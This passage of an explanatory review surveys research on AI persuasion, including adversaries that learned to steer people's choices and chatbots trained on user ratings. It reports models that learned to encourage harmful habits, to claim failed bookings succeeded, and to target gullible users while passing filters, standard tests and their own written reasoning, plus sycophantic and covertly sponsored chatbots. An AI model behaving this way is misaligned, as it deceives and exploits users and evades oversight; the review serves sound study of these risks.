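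Raifer and colleagues say a major goal for future research is to design a sender that balances both players' payoffs. They also want to let the sender write its own messages, which would remove the main limit on what it can do to a receiver.

### Language models as simulated receivers

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) applies the same kind of search to conversations. Its system searches a prepared set of arguments, using a model of what the other person believes and cares about. In a test on people, it was more persuasive than a system that ignored beliefs and concerns. This is better evidence than the hotel test that modelling the receiver helps, although the system needed data from people on every argument.

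A language model can replace that data. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) had ChatGPT play both the persuader and the receiver inside the search, with no training. The aim was to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. To judge how well a conversation was going, the program added a direct request for a donation and had ChatGPT simulate the answer several times.

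In surveys after real conversations, 40 people who had talked to this system estimated their chance of donating at 79% on average, compared with 73% among 35 people who had talked to ChatGPT without the search. The groups were small and the answers varied widely, so the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the survey did not measure donations. People rated the searching system as significantly more convincing. They also rated it as less manipulative, at 2.29 compared with 2.96 on a five-point scale, but people who have been manipulated may not notice.

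More recent systems use simulated receivers to train the persuader. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards the persuader after each turn according to how far the simulated receiver's belief has moved, as measured from the receiver model's internal probabilities. The trained persuader also worked on language models that were not used in its training. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade simulated judges in cases from historical London trials. Training on judges with different biases, instead of only perfectly rational ones, increased the average change in belief by 2.5% to 12%. The judges in that test were also language models, so the gain may not carry over to people.

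The choice of simulated receiver can affect a persuader's measured success rate more than the persuader's skill does. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) tested the same persuasion method, with the same language model, on four sets of simulated receivers. The method succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three sets and 37% on the fourth. Each set defined success differently, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer could report a much higher or lower success rate by choosing a different test.

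Changing the receiver can also reverse a ranking, as it did in the hotel game. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders try to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. In one condition, persuaders had to find out for themselves what the target knew and valued. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 6% of games and human persuaders in 29%. When people played the target, with assigned values and a bonus for following them, o3 succeeded in 51% and human persuaders in 34%. o3's lead with human targets is uncertain because it rests on only 43 and 44 games, but its failure against the program clearly did not carry over to people. Moore and colleagues suggest that people also respond to rhetoric and volunteer information that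 the program did not offer.

Simulated receivers can also err in the other direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people who brought the same requests to a customer-service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The size of the error could be quite different in persuasion, because these customers wanted the agent's help, while a persuader's target may have reasons to resist.

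## Systems that learn to steer from people's reactions

The automated hotel sender predicted the receiver's answer in every round and then searched for the best review. A system can also learn a strategy in advance through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. If the reward depends on how people react, the system learns to produce the reactions that raise it. Training takes far more reactions than researchers can easily collect from people, so they usually train the system on a simulation, and only some later test it on people.

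### Steering choices without words

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested their systems on people in three tasks. Depending on the task, the system controlled only which choices paid off, which picture appeared next or how much money a partner returned. None of the tasks involved persuasive text, so the results are not direct evidence about persuasion with words, but they show how real people respond to a system that has learned to steer them.

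For each task, the researchers first trained a small recurrent network to predict people's next choice, using records of people who had played without any steering. They then used this network to train a second system, which they call the adversary. In two of the tasks, the network also tracked each real participant's choices during the test, and the adversary used the network's memory as a summary of that person's history.

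In the simplest task, people chose 100 times between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make each square pay exactly 25 times, but it earned its own reward only when people picked the target square. The network had learned from 484 people. When 157 new people played, they picked the target 70% of the time, though one might expect 50% because both squares paid equally often. The network itself picked the target 76% of the time when it played against the adversary.

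The adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the person was likely to pick it. It used up the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to pick that square and see them. In one simulation, the player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary placed the other square's rewards on those return trials.

This strategy depended on a model of how people learn. The researchers trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. That adversary achieved only 58% against the network trained on people. The researchers did not test a simple hand-written schedule on people, so the study does not show how much the predictor added. In the hotel experiment, a simple rule had beaten the program with a predictor.

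In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common picture and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 pictures, without seeing how the person responded. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the pictures in random order. The adversary placed more of the rare pictures late in the task, when people made more mistakes with them. The random-order group had played earlier, so people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Still, the result suggests that a system can steer people a little without any information about them as individuals.

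The third task is closest to a persuasion game, because trust matters. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The person lost money if the adversary returned 0 or 25%. In the training data, people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

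The researchers trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. The first, which played against 209 people, began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round, which is the pattern in Sobel's theory of credibility. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. The second, which played against 155 people, also repaid generously at first when investments were small, because it can't equalise earnings if people invest too little. Someone who invests 4 units keeps 16, while the adversary has only 12 even if it returns nothing. The gap between the players' total earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments.

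Some people are easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial reward schedules in the first two kinds of task, using very small recurrent networks, which are easier to interpret. A measure of people's behaviour before the steering began correlated at −0.60 with their susceptibility, accounting for just over a third of the variation. About 36% of people resisted, and according to their fitted networks, they had been almost indifferent at the start. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's records and treating unusual drift as evidence that someone is manipulating the rewards. But drift could also have innocent causes, and a company could use the same measure to find the customers easiest to steer.

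### Training a chatbot on approval

A chatbot company might train its model on users' ratings to make it more helpful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training can produce unintended manipulation. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated sixteenth and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the new model.

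They used four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Someone wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | Replies that did not mention the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something harmful | The reply itself, if the user tried it and had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
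| Someone asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and the researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They chose situations in which the highest ratings went to bad replies, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice. The researchers acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as the booking tool always failing and harmful actions leading to good experiences.

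In the more important test, only some simulated users were easy to exploit. In the conversations about harmful habits, most users rated the model highly for sound advice, but a minority rated it highly for encouraging the habit. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

### How it told users apart

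Each conversation with the model began with a description of the user, which for the exploitable minority included a trait such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Training strengthened whatever link between the description and the reply led to high ratings, without a separate component to predict how a user would rate a reply. A model trained this way can therefore act on a prediction about the user without stating it.

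The training method may have given the minority extra weight. The model learns to imitate the top-rated sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations, so if 2% of users give the highest ratings, they can supply up to about a third of the examples (2 / 6.25).

Exploitable users are easy to identify when they are described as gullible, so the researchers also tried less obvious clues, with exploitable users now making up half of the population. In one version, the only difference was the user's favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use the colour even faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of those with the others, which shows that a model that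 can't identify its targets reliably also harms people outside the target group.

How certain the model has to be depends on the ratings. Suppose harmful encouragement gains *G* rating points with an exploitable user and loses *L* points with anyone else. It raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is exploitable is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 4 and *L* is 6, the threshold is 60%. When half of users are exploitable, a clue passes the threshold if it is just over 1.5 times as common among them as among other users. When only 2% are exploitable, the clue must be about 74 times as common. The experiment in which 2% of users were exploitable used explicit descriptions of character, and in the experiment without any initial clue, half were exploitable. The two experiments therefore don't show that a model could pick out a rare group from conversation alone.

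### Which countermeasures failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This left the harmful behaviour largely unchanged, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with more detailed principles, one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably best. In the conversations about habits and politics, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases that passed. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which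 is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users) and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were the same as the original model's. This is unsurprising, because general tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. A language model could recognise the more blatant cases when given conversations like those used in training, but outside testers usually don't have such conversations.

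The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before each reply. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, so it is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. But the result does show that a company can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal manipulation.

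### Evidence from real users and newer models

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year that involved real people but lower stakes. In that study, training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers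 felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it a few days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This supports two findings from the simulations: users can reward bad behaviour, and ordinary tests can miss it. It does not show that the model learned to target vulnerable people. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

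Newer models differ widely in how much they pressure people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 assistants for manipulation aimed at vulnerable customers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed customers in about 1% to 2% of cases in all five conditions, while the rate for Google's Gemini-3-Flash ranged from 16% to 95%. These rates measure pressure in general, and the study separately estimates whether vulnerable customers faced more of it than others. The rates show that a recent model need not behave this way, but not which part of a model's training made the difference.

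### Equations as simulated receivers

The simulated users in these experiments had fixed weaknesses, which the researchers described in words. Cheng and colleagues instead gave language models equations for how to change their beliefs, so that they could vary the receivers in a controlled way. Their game is a trial in which a prosecutor presents evidence to a court. A Bayesian court calculates the probability of guilt as

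P(guilty | evidence) = P(evidence | guilty) × P(guilty) / [P(evidence | guilty) × P(guilty) + P(evidence | innocent) × P(innocent)]

Grether's rule adds the exponents α and β. With only two possibilities, it is easiest to write in odds:

odds after = (odds before)ᵅ × (likelihood ratio)ᵝ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. Suppose a court starts with a 20% probability of guilt, which is odds of 0.25, and hears testimony with a likelihood ratio of 4.

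| Court | α | β | Odds after the testimony | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| Underweights the evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Underweights the starting probability | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 67% |

A prosecutor who knows which court is listening can adjust to it. The second court needs another independent, equally strong piece of testimony to reach 50%, while the third is already well past it. But Cheng and colleagues used a starting probability of 50% in most of their experiments. That makes the starting odds 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so α doesn't affect the first update.

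Large models could follow such rules at least roughly when instructed to. But even when told to follow Bayes's rule, they convicted more often if the strongest evidence came first, though the order should not matter. Small models often failed to follow the rules, so the researchers trained them with a reward that fell as their stated belief moved away from the correct one. This training reduced their average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range.

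Cheng and colleagues trained the senders against GPT-5-mini, which played the court with the rule in its prompt. The sender's reward was the court's final belief in guilt minus its starting belief. Some senders trained only against Bayesian courts, and others against a mixture that also included courts that cling to their starting belief or prefer evidence that forms a coherent story. The table shows the average rise in belief in guilt, in percentage points, when the senders faced varied courts.

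| Sender | Before training | Trained on Bayesian courts | Trained on varied courts | Relative gain from variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.8 | 39.7 | 44.3 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 2.5% |

The reported gain of 2.5% to 12% is therefore a rise of only one to five percentage points in belief. Mistral's gain could easily be due to chance. Belief started at 50% and could rise by at most 50 points, so the senders had little room to improve. All three senders trained on varied courts did better than GPT-5-mini, which raised belief by 40.6 points without this training.

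The researchers also tested the senders on courts whose α and β they had estimated from verdicts in 446 sessions of London's Old Bailey. Training on varied courts now helped two senders much more, raising Llama's result from 25.7 to 44.0 points and Qwen's from 20.4 to 34.4, but Mistral's fell from 41.9 to 39.0. The researchers estimated α and β as though a single judge had decided every case in a session, although juries took part.

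Varied receivers are also useful for safety tests. In two other games, one model tried to get another to hand over money or say a secret word. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to receivers that followed Bayes's rule but often succeeded against others. A developer who tested it only on Bayesian receivers would have underestimated the danger.

### What each system optimised and who lost

| System | What earned a reward | Who reacted during training | People in the final test |
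|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Choices of the target | Network trained on people | 157 |
| Rare pictures | Errors | Network trained on people | 139 |
| Investment, selfish version | The system's own earnings | Network trained on people | 209 |
| Investment, fair version | Equal total earnings | Network trained on people | 155 |
| Chatbot | High user ratings | Language models | None |
| Prosecutor | Higher belief in guilt | Language model | None |

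The task with two squares produced the clearest steering, but participants may have lost almost no money. Each square paid 25 times in 100 trials, so a person would earn 25 cents by always picking the same square, or an average of 25 cents by choosing at random. A person would also earn 25 cents if the adversary let them collect every reward on the target square and none on the other. Dezfouli and colleagues report what people chose in this task, but not what they earned.

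In the picture task, the adversary was designed to increase errors, and participants made about two more each. In the investment game, the selfish adversary profited from people's trust, but the reported tests don't compare investors' earnings with the 200 units they would have kept by never investing, so they don't show whether dealing with it left people worse off. The fair version used the same method and a similar network, so the difference in how the two treated people came from their objectives.

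The chatbot's objective did include the user's reaction, but a high rating is a poor measure of whether advice helps. Ratings rose during training as the advice became more harmful. A language model judged most of the harm from the text of the replies, and no real person acted on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on decisions about public policy, finance and health, with people in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much the conversation changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

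The prosecutor earned its reward for raising the court's belief in guilt, whether or not the defendant was guilty. This might have helped the court reach the right verdict when the defendant was guilty. If the defendant was innocent, the court would make a mistake, but the defendant would suffer most of the harm. Cheng and colleagues measured the change in belief, not whether the senders made verdicts less accurate, so their experiment shows more effective persuasion of simulated receivers but not harm to them.

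## How much prediction adds to persuasion by chatbots

Most systems that learned to persuade with words were trained on simulated receivers, so their results are weak evidence about people. Several large trials have since had chatbots try to persuade real people. Some varied the information the chatbot had about each person or used a predictor to choose its replies.

A message's effect on one person can be divided into three parts:

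change in opinion = *p* + *m* + *f*

Here *p* is how easily the person changes their mind in general, *m* is how persuasive the message is on average, and *f* is how well this message fits this person. A sender choosing a message for one person can ignore *p*, because it is the same for every message. The sender can learn *m* by trying the messages on other people, so only *f* requires a forecast about the individual. If one message moves people by 6 points on average and another by 4, the second is better only for people whose fit favours it by more than 2 points. If fit hardly varies, the first message is best for almost everyone.

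Better forecasts from people's posting histories, such as those of Park and colleagues, may therefore reflect *p* or *m* and not help with tailoring.

### A large trial of political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 positions on political issues such as immigration, healthcare and taxation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

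A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 3 points more. The extra effect could come from adapting to the individual, but a conversation also takes longer and has room for more arguments, so the researchers needed other comparisons to find out what adaptation contributes.

### Choosing replies with a predictor

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the closest test of using a predictor to tune messages. They trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict from the conversation so far how much a participant's opinion would change. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

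This is similar to the automated hotel sender, which used a predictor to pick one of seven reviews. That sender did worse with people than a simple rule. The reward model did help, but the gain depended on which model wrote the drafts. It added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models and only 0.63 points, on average, to that of commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

A standard formula shows why the drafts matter. If the drafts' true effects and the predictor's scores both follow bell curves, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring draft is

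gain = *r* × *s* × *c*

Here *r* is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects. The factor *c* depends on the number of drafts and is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. With *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 1 point, choosing from 12 drafts gains about half a point per reply. If the drafts are half as varied, the gain halves, while increasing their number from 12 to 20 raises it by only 15%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models produce more consistent replies, so there is less to gain from choosing among them with the reward model. In their study, all the drafts for a reply used the same persuasion strategy, so a predictor that could choose between strategies might achieve more.

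The reward model raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But their small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to check every reply and on data from tens of thousands of conversations with people, so the result doesn't show that a small model could do this without such help.

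It is also unclear how much of the gain came from forecasting the individual. The reward model had access to what the participant had written, so it could have favoured replies that suited that person, but it could also have favoured replies that work on most people. Researchers could separate the two by hiding the participant's messages from the reward model and measuring how much of the gain remains.

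### What personal data added

The researchers did test whether knowing facts about a person in advance made chatbots more persuasive. In the first experiment, some chatbots received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In later experiments, they also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI, both to fine-tune models and to help the reward model choose replies. Across these methods, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point.

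The table compares this with other ways of making the chatbots more persuasive. The last column gives the baseline, which is the effect without the change. Hackenburg and colleagues added most of these baselines in the version accepted by the journal *Science*.

| Change | Added effect, in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
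| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 instead of August 2024 version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |

The figure for computing power is a projection from a trend across models. Among commercial models alone, the trend was too uncertain to show any benefit from size.

Personal data raised the persuasive effect by about 5%, and an instruction to use facts and evidence raised it by 27%. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two of the strategies that depend most on the listener, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the listener's views, while moral reframing ties the argument to the listener's values.

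The comparison probably understates the value of adapting to people, because chatbots without personal data still read what participants wrote to them. It measures only the benefit of knowing about someone before the conversation begins. Advance information could matter more for a leaflet or an advertisement, which can't be adjusted as the reader responds. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which single messages that GPT-4 tailored to as many as nine personal attributes were no more effective than a good generic message.

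### Facts, and the cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to the number of checkable claims a chatbot makes. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points of persuasion it added. The reward model must have selected for something else too, unless the claims it favoured were unusually persuasive.

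A later experiment is more direct evidence that the volume of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people, including champion debaters. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, the AI was 4.1 points more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and the AI's lead disappeared. Length, speed and number of claims changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But the AI could still have adapted to each listener when its messages were shorter and slower, so its lead evidently did not depend on predicting each listener better.

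More persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. In the 2025 trials, a language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The instruction to use facts lowered it more, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

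The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions, training and personal data they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Choosing replies only by their predicted effect also doesn't favor true claims unless listeners respond better to them, and listeners may not. In the comparison with debaters, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

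### GPT-4 in debates

A smaller experiment appeared to show a large benefit from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 short debates against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued for an assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

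The main result compares GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents without it. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher with GPT-4. The researchers also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is 1.812 / 2.812 and excludes ties. However, the comparison changes both the opponent and the opponent's information. GPT-4 without personal data also had an estimated advantage of 21.9% over people, but this was not statistically significant.

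Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the value of that data. The original article reported a significant difference (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with personal data (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, *P* = 0.07), which is compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit. Human opponents who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

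Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict with the political trials. Each kind of opponent took part in only 150 debates. In a simpler analysis, the comparison between GPT-4 with personal data and human opponents had an uncertainty of ±0.24 points on the five-point scale, or about ±6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. An experiment of this size had almost no chance of detecting a benefit of 0.43 points, and could easily overestimate a small benefit.

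The format may account for some of the difference too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which kept it from overwhelming people with facts and may have made the choice of argument matter more. Participants also had to defend a side, and they tended to become more convinced of it in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. The kind of data is a less likely explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbot participants' own reasons for their opinions, which should help more in choosing an argument than age or employment, and still found only a small benefit.

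Other experiments also have conflicting results. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which neither customised messages nor conversations with a bot worked better than a single basic argument. The 2025 trials had similar results for customising but found a clear advantage for conversation. By contrast, a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more, including in how much they were willing to pay. The benefit of matching may depend on the product or issue and on the trait the message is matched to, so a small average benefit in politics doesn't rule out a larger one elsewhere.

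### From opinions to purchases

A seller can learn a customer's tastes by asking what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books in each set of results as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

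| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with participants who noticed no bias counted as zero.

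The conversation alone made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, even though the sponsored books were chosen at random and the chatbot had no separate model of the customer. The label reduced the share only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers ran the last two versions about three weeks after the others, so comparisons between the earlier and later versions are a little less reliable.

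Tailoring may have helped chatbots get customers to choose sponsored books. Chatbots that were told to persuade related sponsored books to the customer's tastes more often than they did the other books, by 65 percentage points. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when this gap was larger. But their choices were more strongly associated with caveats about the other books and dull descriptions of them. The estimates overlap, and the models chose these tactics in response to each customer, so the effect of tailoring can't be determined from them. For example, a customer who already liked a sponsored book's genre would be more likely to choose the book and would also make it easy for the chatbot to tailor the description.

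To see whether participants valued the book they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. It is weak evidence that nobody was left worse off, because with about 400 people per version, a difference of six percentage points could easily go undetected. The offer also doesn't show whether participants would have preferred the book they would have found without the persuasion. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of all participants in the persuasion versions switched from the book to the dollar, compared with about 1% on the search page.

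### Decisions with a correct answer

Harm is easier to measure when a choice can be right or wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

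The explanations had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's decisions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive version did not increase this further. Much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong, which may explain why accuracy did not improve. Telling a model to sound persuasive therefore doesn't guarantee that it will change more choices. The explanations were not tailored, and they supported GPT-4o's honest prediction rather than trying to sell something, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a sender with its own interests.

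### Opinions and actions

The political trials measured opinions, but a sender usually wants people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

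The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Using facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model combine strategies, added 23.7. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. These correlations are uncertain because there are so few data points, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

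A predictor learns to predict whatever outcome its training data contain, so a reward model trained on opinion change might favour long, factual replies when another approach would produce more signatures or sales. A campaign that relied on it might also target the wrong people, because opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who did. A forecast of who is likely to act, *p* in the earlier formula, could therefore help a sender choose whom to contact, even though it doesn't help them choose a message.

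The study with expert persuaders also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what donations achieve, and they did not use a reward model to select its replies. The donations were real but small, so they don't show how people would respond to a request for a large or regular donation.

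### One conversation and a long relationship

Some of the effect of a single conversation can last, but most of it fades. One month after the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the study with expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A company that talks to the same customer every week could renew the effect and learn from each response, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

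*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the closest trial to this, used people's interaction history instead of only their demographics. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third started each day with no information about the person.

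Personalisation did not make people more willing to follow advice. After the first day, both groups with personalised chatbots, one using memories and the other a questionnaire, reported being less willing than the control group. The memory-based chatbot had no memories yet, so its instructions to personalise may have been the cause, rather than any information about the user. Willingness rose in all groups, and the questionnaire group partly caught up with the control group. People also felt closer to the chatbot over time, whether or not it remembered them.

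Two results suggest that memory might matter. In a separate task at the end, people who had used the memory-based chatbot accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster over the five days, which would give a sender more information for later predictions. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they need repeating. None of the chatbots had a product or opinion to promote, and the trial measured reactions to advice rather than persuasion towards a sender's goal.

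| Experiment | Outcome | Contact with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Political chatbots | Opinions | One conversation, with some follow-up after a month |
| Debates with GPT-4 | Opinions | One debate |
| Expert persuaders | Opinions and small donations | Separate conversations, with follow-up after months |
| Petitions | Opinions, signatures and donations | Short conversations |
| Book shopping | Choice of a book | One session |
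| Explanations | Correct or incorrect decisions | One session with 20 decisions |
| Relationship advice | Reported willingness to follow advice, closeness and disclosure | Five daily conversations |

*MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to persuade the same user in conversations over several years. Its memory stores past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that have worked, and how the user negotiates. To find out how much such a memory adds to persuasion, researchers would have to randomly give it to some chatbots and not others, then track what people buy, sign or pay over months.

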